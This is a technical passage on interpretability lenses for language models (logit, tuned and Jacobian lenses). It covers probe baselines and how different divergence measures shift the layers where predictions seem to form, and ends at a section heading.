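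Both Billa and Nadaf also tried to change the models' answers by adding a vector to the hidden state, but their results differ on whether the logit lens identifies the layers where this works best. Billa's vectors represented particular answers. For four of the five types of question, they worked best, or almost best, at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate. The tuned lens identified the best layer for only one type. Nadaf's vectors represented a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and worked best at layers 2 to 8, more than 20 layers before the answers became readable. The logit lens may therefore be a good guide to where a model can use a ready-made answer, but a poor guide to where it determines which task to perform.

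Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens does not always change the results, and it can make them worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant change. This check was exploratory and covered one training run and only some of the layers. In *LatentLens* (2026), which examines how language models process images, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four models and did worse in the other three. In a version of OLMo, it made the early layers more interpretable but lowered the score by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A researcher who used only the tuned lens could have mistaken this drop for a late phase of the model.

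Newer work often compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained translator with an average of a hidden state's effects on the output. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) measured a signal's strength across the layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found the logit-lens profile flat from layer 0 to layer 33, so the position of its peak carries no information about depth. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) found the logit lens unreliable on images before about layer 50 of one large model, but better than the Jacobian lens in the late layers of three Qwen models.

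### When both lenses agree

If both lenses show a bend at the same layer, as they do at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, that is evidence against the simplest artefact. In that artefact, the information was already available in earlier layers, and the model only rotated it towards the output directions. A well-trained translator would have undone that rotation and removed the bend.

The agreement is weaker evidence against other artefacts, because both lenses end with the same normalisation and output matrix, and both curves in Balogh's comparison show top-1 accuracy averaged over the same tokens. If the bend comes from averaging over many tokens, or from counting only the top-ranked token, it will appear with both lenses. Plotting log-odds for individual tokens would test these possibilities better than adding another lens that ends in the same matrix.

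Both lenses can also miss a real boundary. Suppose layer 5 is the first to encode whether a quotation is still open, and the closing quotation mark is twenty words away. This information hardly affects the next word, so both lenses may show no change at layer 5, though a probe trained to detect open quotations could find one. Smooth curves from both lenses are therefore evidence that next-word prediction develops smoothly, but not that the model's other computations do.

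A bend that both lenses share can also reflect a genuine change in how the model encodes an answer. Suppose two coordinates of the hidden state are each 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" if they are equal and "no" if they differ. Neither coordinate alone predicts the answer. Leaving normalisation aside, no affine map followed by a fixed output matrix can reliably separate the two cases. If layer 20 multiplies the coordinates and writes the product in the "yes" direction, the readings from both lenses will jump there. The information was already present before layer 20, but that layer did more than rotate it, because neither lens could have computed the product.

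## How a trained lens shapes what early layers seem to say

The tuned lens corrects for drift by training a map for each layer, but it has to output a distribution over the vocabulary even where the hidden states contain nothing it can use to predict the next token. In that case the training objective alone determines the output, and it favours common words. A plot of top-ranked tokens can then suggest that a model starts by guessing common words and later switches to using the context, even if its early layers are doing something else.

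### The best output without information

Belrose and colleagues train each layer's map to minimise the average of KL(final prediction || lens output). Suppose the hidden states at some layer are unrelated to the final predictions. The lens can then do no better than output one fixed distribution q for every text. Write p for the model's final prediction on a given text, and p̄ for the average of p over all the training texts. The average divergence splits into two terms:

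average of KL(p || q) = average of KL(p || p̄) + KL(p̄ || q)

Only KL(p̄ || q) depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p̄, so the best fixed output is the average of the model's final predictions. A well-trained language model predicts each token about as often as it occurs, so this average is close to the overall token frequencies. The tuned lens can approximate this average by setting its matrix to zero and choosing a suitable constant vector.

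This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "Paris" and "seven", and three equally common prompts. The table gives the tokens' probabilities in that order.

| | Lens, no information | Lens, partial information | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She flew to" | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 |
| "She counted to" | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.55 |
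| "She walked to" | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Prompts with "the" ranked first | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average probability of "the" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average KL from the final prediction | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 |

When the hidden states carry no information about the prompt, the lens ranks "the" first on all three prompts, although the model's final prediction does so on only one. Other fixed outputs have a higher average KL, such as 0.26 when each token gets a third and 0.71 when "the" gets 90 per cent. In the middle column, the hidden states distinguish "counted" from the other two verbs but not "flew" from "walked", so the best output for those two prompts is the average of their final predictions.

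The model in this example need not represent "the" in its early layers, even though the columns look from left to right as if it first predicts "the" everywhere and then replaces it with better predictions.

### Common words in the first layer of Pythia

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found this pattern in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, decoded every layer with published tuned lenses, and sorted the top-ranked tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33 per cent at the final layer.

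They call this "guess-then-refine", meaning that early layers propose common tokens as statistical guesses and later layers replace them using the context. Their explanation resembles the derivation above. They argue that early layers have gathered little context, and that without information about the input the best strategy is to pick a common token. They attribute this strategy to the model and its pre-training. But the argument applies more directly to the lens, because lens training penalises what the lens predicts from layer 1 and pre-training does not.

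Gupta and colleagues also found that almost 80 per cent of the first layer's top-ten tokens in Pythia 6.9B differ from the model's final choice, which they interpret as heavy revision. However, a lens that always ranked the same common token first would also disagree with at least two-thirds of the final predictions, because the ten most common tokens together account for only about a third of them.

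With the logit lens, the pattern reverses, and tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues think that the logit lens fails to decode these layers, and that rare tokens dominate because they make up 98 per cent of a 50,000-token vocabulary, so an arbitrary readout will usually land on one. This explanation is plausible, but the tuned lens may also have a default, which is to output common tokens when a layer is unreadable. Neither lens's output describes the model at such a layer.

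### What the lens checks exclude

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the tuned lens causes the pattern. They compared each token's average probability at several layers of Pythia 6.9B with its average at the final layer. The tuned lens's averages matched, while the logit lens greatly underestimated common tokens in early layers. This rules out a lens that simply inflates the probability of common tokens, but it doesn't rule out averaging, which leaves these averages unchanged. In the three-token example, "the" has an average probability of 0.50 in every column, even though the number of prompts on which it ranks first falls from three to one.

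They also retrained the lens after cutting the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000. This token makes up 4 to 5 per cent of the text, and they wanted to test whether the lens ranks it highly only because it is so common in training. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers.

Their description of the cut fits two procedures. They may have skipped most training positions where the model predicts "the", which in the example means leaving out "She walked to". The other two final predictions average 0.40 for "the" and 0.30 for each alternative, so a lens with no information would still rank "the" first.

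Alternatively, they may have divided the term for "the" in the KL sum by 1,000. An ideal lens without information would then give "the" a probability of only 0.1 per cent. Even with full information, an ideal lens would give it at most 0.2 per cent on any of the three prompts, so "the" should not rank first at any layer. If it still did, either training stopped short of the optimum, or the lens raised "the" along with similar words because it has no separate parameters for each token. With either procedure, the result does not distinguish a hidden state that encodes "the" from one that encodes nothing about the next token.

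Gupta and colleagues also argue that a lens artefact would appear at every layer, because every layer's map is trained with the same loss function. This is a good argument against the lens having a fixed preference for common tokens. But the averaging effect fades as the lens can read more from the hidden state, as happens across the columns of the table, even though the loss function doesn't change.

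The checks therefore exclude only a cruder explanation than averaging. The data do support a more modest conclusion, which is that an affine map can extract little about the next token from the first layers of these models. A model that guesses common words early would produce this result. So would a model that uses its early layers for something else, such as combining word pieces, and has not yet formed any prediction. (The objection does not affect a separate patching experiment on multiple-choice questions, which uses no lens.)

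Other kinds of lens also have default outputs. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* used the Jacobian lens on GPT-OSS-20B to choose among four directions of movement. At layers 11 to 16, the lens gave "DOWN" at 73 to 88 per cent of positions, and its accuracy was close to chance in the layers where the direction signal was strongest. Trained probes did much better, so a default output doesn't show that a layer lacks the information either.

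### The current token and real frequency effects

If layer 1 contained no information about the text, an ideal lens would rank the same token first on every text. In Pythia 6.9B, up to a quarter of the top-ranked tokens came from outside the ten most common, so the lens extracts some information from this layer. The most obvious candidate is the current token. A lens that can extract only the current token will output the average prediction over all texts that end in that token. This is roughly a bigram prediction, which guesses the next token from the one before it.

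*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides evidence that models make bigram predictions early. Chang and Bergen searched trained models for small sets of weights that reproduce these predictions when nearly all other weights are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to produce token-by-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with the bigram model's. These weights were concentrated in the first layer's MLP, but the search favoured that MLP even in a randomly initialised model. Removing the weights from the trained models badly damaged their predictions, which is stronger evidence than their location.

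Bigrams may also partly explain why later tokens in an answer reach the top rank at earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues report that when Pythia 6.9B gives a three-token factual answer, the first token reaches the top rank at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. They conclude that the later tokens need less computation. But in their example, "New York City", the word "York" often follows "New" in ordinary text. Comparing these results with bigram predictions would show how much of the difference goes beyond familiar word pairs.

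Their result for parts of speech has a similar weakness. Determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5, while content words such as nouns do so closer to layer 20. A lens that outputs "the" by default will match the model's final prediction in early layers whenever that prediction is "the", even if the model itself only arrives at it in layer 20. They check the result by stopping the model at intermediate layers, but they decode those layers with the same tuned lens.

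*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides better evidence that common tokens settle earlier. With the logit lens, predictions converge at 61 to 72 per cent of the model's depth for common tokens and at 78 to 90 per cent for rare ones. The logit lens has no training that could favour common tokens, and in Pythia 6.9B it underrates them in early layers, which should make them appear to settle later. The difference also remained with a tuned lens in all five models tested. Token frequency therefore seems to have a real effect on how soon the model's eventual prediction appears. This is not evidence that early layers predict "the" when the eventual prediction is a rare word.

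### Probes that learn the task themselves

The tuned lens is a kind of probe, and researchers have long debated how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

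They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. A linear probe predicting parts of speech from ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network.

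Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. A small difference in accuracy between layers can therefore reflect how well the probe memorises from each one.

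Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but criticise this design. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task. For words it hasn't seen, a probe can do no better on the control task than guess the most frequent label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored as the least selective on control tasks, although other tests had indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the representation, so that memorising adds to the total.

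Belrose and colleagues knew of this problem, which is one reason they trained the tuned lens on the model's own predictions. But this only protects against the lens learning information that the final layer lacks. The lens can still learn something that the final layer has and an early layer does not, and token frequencies are the simplest example.

### Baselines for a trained lens

The most direct control is a lens that receives no hidden state and learns only a constant output. It would rank the same common token first on every text, so 100 per cent of its top-ranked tokens would be among the ten most common. The percentage for the first layer of Pythia 6.9B is therefore informative only to the extent that it falls below 100.

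Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this comparison into a general measure. For a chosen family of predictors, the usable information that a hidden state h gives about an outcome y is

I(h → y) = H(y | nothing) − H(y | h)

The two H terms are the average log loss of the best predictor in the family, first without access to h and then with it. The result is zero when h is unrelated to y, whichever words the lens ranks first. For the columns of the three-token table, it is 0, 0.14 and 0.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

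Xu and colleagues point out that processing can increase usable information, even though it cannot increase the total information about the input. This makes usable information a suitable measure for layerwise curves.

A bigram baseline needs more care, because subtracting its score from the probe's can hide what the hidden state adds. Suppose the current token alone lowers the loss by 1 nat, and the hidden state alone also lowers it by 1 nat. The difference is zero, even if the hidden state contains only information from earlier in the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) solves this by training one probe on the current token and the hidden state, and another on the current token and a constant. The difference between their scores measures what the hidden state adds to the current token.

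Another option is to pair each hidden state with the final prediction from a different, randomly chosen position, then train the lens as usual. The hidden states, the predictions and the size of the map stay the same, but the lens can learn only the average prediction. Balcells, Lee and colleagues used a similar control in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six language models long sequences of letters from random processes with known probabilities, and trained lenses to output the true probabilities of the next letter. Lenses trained on shuffled or random targets did substantially worse, so the hidden states contained relevant information.

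They also trained ordinary tuned lenses on the models' own predictions. In early-to-middle layers, these lenses came closer to the true probabilities than the models' final outputs did. Most of the final outputs were already better than letter frequencies alone, so the lenses could not have done this just by defaulting to the average. A tuned lens can therefore reveal real information in early layers, and a control can show that it has done so.

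Researchers can also restrict shuffling to examples that share a feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control. An equivalent control for a lens would shuffle predictions only among positions with the same current token. The control lens could then learn bigram predictions, and the gap between it and the real lens would measure the use of context beyond the current token.

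In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes trained on shuffled labels for a bracket-matching task scored between 24.15 and 24.32 per cent at every layer, against a base rate of 24.23 per cent. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100 per cent. Because the control curve is flat, probe training alone cannot have produced a bend in the real probes' curve.

Some of the earlier results also look weaker when compared with a baseline. Balogh reports a tuned-lens accuracy of 3.5 per cent on Wikipedia text at the embedding of GPT-2 Small, before any layer has run. Always answering "the" would probably score about as well, since "the" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of such text. Accuracy after the first layer is 9.0 per cent, so token frequency alone could account for around half of it.

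Lombardo and colleagues found that, after the first layer, their lenses rank the model's final token first at roughly 20 to 33 per cent of positions, and they conclude that predictive information is present from the earliest layers. A lens that always named the same token would probably score lower, but a bigram baseline would show how much comes from the current token alone. They also point out that their lenses have similar losses on training and validation text. That excludes overfitting, but a lens that had learned only token frequencies would also have similar losses on both.

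Belrose and colleagues show that a lens can mislead without a baseline. They projected vectors from the weights of Pythia 125M onto the vocabulary and scored the similarity of the top-ranked words. For one set of attention vectors, the score rose from 0.075 with the logit lens to 0.124 with the tuned lens, but it also rose from 0.070 to 0.116 when the weights were randomly shuffled. The gap between real and shuffled weights grew only from 0.005 to 0.008, so nearly all of the improvement came from the lens.

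### Training text and the size of the map

If a lens defaults to the average prediction, its output on uninformative layers should depend on its training text. Even on the same model, a lens trained on computer code should assign more probability to brackets and line breaks, and one trained on novels should assign more to commas and "the". Belrose and colleagues trained most of their lenses on text from each model's own pre-training data, and used the Pile, a mixed collection of text, where that data was unavailable. Retraining the lenses on different text would be a simple test of the guess-then-refine account. If the tokens predicted at early layers change with the training text, they reflect the lens more than the model.

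The amount of training should also matter, because the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. On an unreadable layer, its top-ranked tokens should shift from rare to common as training proceeds. Training on very little data may also make the lens perform poorly. The tuned lenses in *LatentLens*, which did so badly in the late layers of one model, were trained on only about 1.15 million image tokens, compared with around 65 million text tokens for those of Belrose and colleagues.

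A trained lens can work nearly as well with far fewer parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) restricts the lens's matrix to rank r, which cuts the parameters per layer from d² + d to 2dr + d, where d is the length of the hidden state. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, rank 64 needs about 99,000 parameters instead of 591,000. Accuracy in matching the final prediction improved quickly up to that rank and only slightly beyond it. For the full-size lens, the KL divergence at the final layer ranged from 0.039 to 0.049 across three random seeds, so a bend of about 0.01 in a plot of KL divergence by layer could be noise.

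Hewitt and Liang found that smaller probes memorise less. Reducing their neural network probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy on the real task. A smaller lens should likewise be less able to learn its own bigram predictions from the current token, but it would still default to common words because the constant vector alone can produce them.

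## Distances between a layer's prediction and the final one

Researchers plot a lens's output as a curve by reducing the tens of thousands of token probabilities at each layer to one number, usually a distance from the model's final prediction. Changing the distance metric can move the apparent transition by ten layers or more, even with the same model, lens and text.

### What each measure responds to

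Write p(i) for the final probability of token i and q(i) for its probability at an earlier layer. The forward KL divergence, which the tuned lens's training minimises, weights each token by its final probability:

KL(final || layer) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i) / q(i))

It is large when the layer gives little probability to a token that the final prediction favours. How the layer distributes the rest of its probability hardly matters. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

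KL(layer || final) = Σ q(i) · ln(q(i) / p(i))

The reverse KL is large when the layer gives substantial probability to tokens that have almost none in the final prediction. Suppose the final prediction is split evenly between "Paris" and "the", while the layer gives "the" 99.9 per cent and "Paris" 0.1 per cent. The forward KL is 2.76 because the layer gives "Paris" so little probability, but the reverse KL is only 0.69. If the two distributions are swapped, the forward KL is 0.69 and the reverse KL is 2.76.

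Neither KL divergence has an upper limit, and both can become infinite when a computer rounds a tiny probability to zero. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports non-finite values in the final layers of a Llama model and therefore analyses ranks. The median rank is 0.14 in early layers, 0.46 in middle layers and 0.82 in late ones. Any steadily rising curve, whether straight or exponential, would give about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 if the three groups of layers were equal in size. The ranks therefore show that the divergence grows with depth, but not where the curve bends.

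The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JS = ½ · KL(p || m) + ½ · KL(q || m)

Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, always finite and never larger than ln 2, or about 0.69. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Beyond Entropy* (2026) use it instead of KL for these reasons. Its drawback is that it saturates. Once a layer's prediction and the final one have almost no probability in common, the value is close to its maximum, and further differences barely change it. Total variation, ½ · Σ |p(i) − q(i)|, is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It cannot exceed 1, and it saturates in the same way.

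Entropy, −Σ q(i) · ln q(i), measures how spread out a layer's prediction is, without comparing it with any other prediction. So a layer that puts all its probability on the wrong word has the same entropy as one that puts it all on the right word.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that the layer and the final prediction have in common. It depends only on ranks, so near-ties around rank k can have a large effect on it. If the tokens in fifth and sixth place have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change in those probabilities can swap them and move the top-5 overlap by 20 percentage points while every other measure barely changes.

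### The 40-layer example in five measures

In the earlier example, the correct token's logit lead over 49,999 tied competitors grows by 0.5 per layer and ends at 20. The first row of the table gives each measure's value at layer 0, and the other rows give the fraction of its total drop that has occurred by later layers.

| Layer | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Entropy |
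|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (value) | 10.82 | 9.18 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 10.82 |
| 5 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 46% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 17 | 78% | 12% | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| 20 | 89% | 37% | 51% | 31% | 25% |
| 22 | 94% | 62% | 72% | 54% | 48% |
| 26 | 99% | 93% | 95% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

At layer 17, someone who plots forward KL would conclude that the model has moved most of the way to its final prediction, while someone who plots reverse KL or total variation would conclude that it has barely started. If we define the transition layer as the first one at which a measure is below half its starting value, it is layer 11 for forward KL, layer 20 for Jensen–Shannon, layer 22 for reverse KL and total variation, and layer 23 for entropy.

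Most of these shapes arise because the final prediction gives the correct token a probability of 99.99 per cent. If q is the layer's probability for that token, forward KL is almost exactly −ln q and total variation is almost exactly 1 − q, so they repeat the log-probability and probability curves respectively. Reverse KL is roughly the layer's probability on wrong tokens multiplied by a penalty that depends on how firmly the final prediction excludes them. If the final lead were 40 instead of 20, the reverse KL at layer 0 would rise from 9.2 to 29.2, while the forward KL would stay at 10.8.

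The result also depends on which type of entropy is used. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) also considers Rényi entropy, ln(Σ q(i)^α) / (1 − α), in which a higher α gives less weight to unlikely tokens. By layer 17 of the example, ordinary entropy has fallen 6 per cent of the way, compared with 55 per cent for Rényi entropy with α = 2 and 78 per cent in the limit of very large α, where only the top token counts.

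The table omits top-5 overlap because here it depends on how the software breaks ties. Tied tokens fill four of the top five places. Breaking ties by position in the vocabulary gives an overlap of 100 per cent from layer 1, while breaking them at random keeps it at about 20 per cent until the last layer.

Storing only part of each distribution can also change the measured distance. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) keeps the 256 most likely tokens at each layer of six open models and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹ to any token that appears in only one of the two lists being compared. In the 40-layer example, this rescaling would raise the correct token's probability at layer 17 from 9 to 95 per cent. Reverse KL would then have completed 96 per cent of its fall by that layer, instead of 12 per cent, provided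 both lists kept the same tied tokens. Real predictions rarely have such a flat tail, so the effect should be smaller, but it will be strongest in the early layers, where predictions tend to be flattest.

### Confidence and temperature

All these measures except top-k overlap also respond to how sharp a prediction is. Dividing every logit by the same number, the temperature, changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. The next table shows layer 17 of the example with its logits divided by a temperature of two-thirds, which multiplies them by 1.5.

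| | Original logits | Logits × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 9% | 87% |
| Forward KL | 2.41 | 0.13 |
| Reverse KL | 8.06 | 0.78 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Total variation | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Entropy | 10.15 | 1.75 |

A layer that only rescaled the logits in this way would look like the most important layer in the network on most of these plots. Real layers can rescale logits like this, for instance by removing a large outlier coordinate.

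Confidence does change in the late layers of real models. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, had three models classify news articles as real or fake and decoded each layer with the logit lens. In the two models with 32 layers, the answer emerged at around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy, and the final layers lowered it again. The average gap between confidence and accuracy after the last layer was smallest for Llama-3-8B on one of the three datasets, at 1.6 percentage points. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also found that entropy sometimes increases in the last layers of Pythia models.

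Confidence also complicates comparisons between models. *Lngram* (2026) adds a memory for short token sequences to a language model and finds a lower forward KL than in a baseline model across most middle and later layers. It concludes that information relevant to the prediction enters the network earlier. That may be right, but the same result could occur if the intermediate layers were closer to the final layer only in confidence. When an early layer's prediction is nearly uniform, forward KL approximately equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the final prediction, so a model with a less certain final prediction starts with a lower forward KL.

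As a control, the analyst can fit a temperature for each layer by minimising the average forward KL on one sample of text, then plot the divergence on another sample. If a bend in the curve disappears, the layers around it mostly changed the model's confidence. If the bend remains, they changed the order of the tokens or the relative gaps between their scores.

This control can also create a jump. In the 40-layer example, multiplying the logits of layer l by 40/l reproduces the final prediction exactly, so after fitting, forward KL is 10.8 at layer 0 and zero from layer 1 onwards. Fitting removes the growing lead as if it were only a change of scale, although it could equally be accumulating evidence. The jump is less extreme on real text because all tokens share one temperature. Sharper predictions reduce the divergence where the layer ranks the right token first and increase it where the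 layer is wrong. As with corrections for outlier dimensions, it seems best to show the raw and fitted curves together.

This control is still needed with a tuned lens. The final normalisation comes after the translator and cancels any overall scaling, so the translator can't multiply the logits by a constant. But it can still adjust confidence by lengthening or shortening its output along directions that the unembedding ignores. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on final-layer neurons that regulate the model's confidence by writing to such directions.

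### The mid-network transition in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues use the logit lens to compare each layer's prediction with the final one, and they cite the KL divergence and top-5 overlap as further evidence for a mid-network transition in Llama 3.1 70B. The KL divergence starts to drop and the overlap starts to rise at around the layer where the cosine between the updates and the hidden state changes sign. Lad and colleagues report a similar curve for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, in which the prediction gets little closer to the final one in the first half of the network and the KL divergence falls after that.

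This shape is more or less surprising depending on the direction of the KL divergence, which Csordás and colleagues do not specify. Under reverse KL, perfectly steady growth produces a flat first half followed by a drop, as in the 40-layer example. Under forward KL, steady growth produces a curve that falls from the start, so a flat first half would need another explanation, such as representation drift or a real change in what the layers do. The top-5 overlap helps because it doesn't depend on the softmax, but it comes from the same lens, so drift could bend both curves at the same layer.

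Csordás and colleagues skip a layer and measure how much the model's output changes, using the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities. They explain that this non-standard choice gives clearer plots than KL divergence. It also gives most weight to predictions that concentrate on a few tokens. If 40 per cent of the probability moves from one token to another, the distance is 0.57. If the same 40 per cent moves from 400 tokens holding 0.1 per cent each to 400 others, the distance is 0.03, although total variation is 0.4 in both cases. They also take the maximum over tokens, which adds to this emphasis. The plots are therefore informative about confident predictions, which are common in worked maths problems, but might not show large changes in open-ended predictions.

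*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* uses these curves to identify transition layers in Qwen2.5 models and in versions of them trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its three rules pick the layer where the cosine turns positive, the layer where KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer where top-5 overlap first exceeds 0.3. Some of its results on the GSM8K maths questions follow.

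| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 57 | 59 |

The paper treats all three as signs of one transition from computation to refinement, but in Qwen2.5-32B they are up to 13 layers apart. Part of the gap arises because a sign change marks one point on a curve, while half the maximum marks the middle of a decline that may have begun much earlier. If KL divergence in this model starts to fall near layer 46 and is halfway down by layer 57, the results agree with those of Csordás and colleagues about where the decline begins. But the "transition" would then be a gradual decline over more than ten layers.

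The value of 1 for the distilled 1.5B model is almost certainly an artefact. The same rule gives layer 20 for this model on a language-understanding test and layer 24 on competition maths. A rule based on half the maximum depends heavily on the highest point of the curve, so a spike at the first layer would be enough to produce a value of 1. The paper describes both of its lens-based measures as somewhat unstable.

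### Other measures, other layers

Hu applied several measures to the same generated text and found that they change at different depths. Entropy falls in the middle of the network, the top-ranked token settles late, and reverse KL declines gradually. In gpt-oss-20B, which has 24 layers, the median token settles at 87 per cent of the depth. Hu interprets this order to mean that the distribution first concentrates and the model's choice of token is fixed later. For tokens that follow this order, the distribution in the middle layers is already fairly concentrated, but often on a token other than the final one. The restriction to 256 tokens may make the distribution seem to concentrate earlier than it does.

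*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to estimate how much effort each token takes. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence from the final prediction is at most 0.5, and it counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of layers. In two sample answers from GPT-OSS-120B, only 14 and 19 per cent of the tokens count as deep-thinking. By Hu's criterion, at least half of the tokens in the smaller gpt-oss-20B settle at 87 per cent of the depth or later. The models and prompts differ, so the criterion may not explain the whole gap. But a token can easily meet the Jensen–Shannon threshold while the top prediction is still switching between two candidates.

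Chen and colleagues report that answers with a higher share of deep-thinking tokens are more often correct. For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, the correlation was 0.87 on the 2025 AIME and 0.90 on HMMT, both maths competitions. When they replaced Jensen–Shannon divergence with forward KL, the correlation fell to −0.70 on AIME and 0.41 on HMMT. A researcher who had started with forward KL could have concluded from the AIME result that answers with a higher share of these tokens are less often correct.

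They suspect that forward KL becomes artificially small in early layers, which spread probability over many tokens that later layers exclude. Forward KL does penalise this spreading only lightly, but it is still large for a layer whose prediction is flat when the final prediction is confident. In the 40-layer example, it is 10.8.

A simpler explanation may be that they used the same threshold, 0.5, for both measures. They also tested a threshold of 0.75 for Jensen–Shannon, which is above its maximum in natural units, so they presumably worked in bits, where the maximum is 1. In the 40-layer example, a threshold of 0.5 bits gives layer 20 with Jensen–Shannon and layer 24 with forward KL. Each correlation also rests on only five groups of answers, so a change of sign matters less than it might seem.

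*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule but sets the threshold separately for each architecture. This makes sense if the curves have different scales, but it means differences in settling depth between architectures partly reflect the thresholds.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, found a similar disagreement in models of protein sequences, even with a tuned lens. In the ESM2 family, KL divergence falls slowly with depth, but in the larger models agreement on the top-ranked token rises most in the final layers. They conclude that later layers mainly refine confidence and rarely change the predicted token. But the late rise in agreement means that the final layers often change the top token. Near-ties could reconcile the two results. If the two leading candidates go from 29 and 30 per cent to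 30 and 29, the top token changes but forward KL is only 0.0003.

Comparing adjacent layers, instead of comparing each layer with the final one, can also produce a boundary. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between adjacent layers. The divergence is large in the shallow layers, falls rapidly after about layer 18 and then stays near zero, which suggests that the prediction hardly changes after that.

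When the prediction changes only slightly between adjacent layers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them shrinks with the square of the change. If the same total change is spread over twice as many layers, each value falls to about a quarter and their sum to about half. In the 40-layer example, no two adjacent layers differ by more than about 0.008, and all forty values add up to about 0.06, although the first and last layers differ by 0.69. The divergence between adjacent layers can therefore stay near zero while the prediction gradually changes a lot. Plotting the divergence from the final layer as well would show whether the prediction has settled.

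*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) compares two measures of a layer's distance from the final prediction. One is the KL divergence from the full final distribution, which always reaches zero at the last layer. The other is the KL divergence from a distribution that gives the final prediction's top token 100 per cent. This measure ends higher when the model is less certain, so its curve reflects both progress towards the answer and the difficulty of the prompt.

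### Averages and individual tokens

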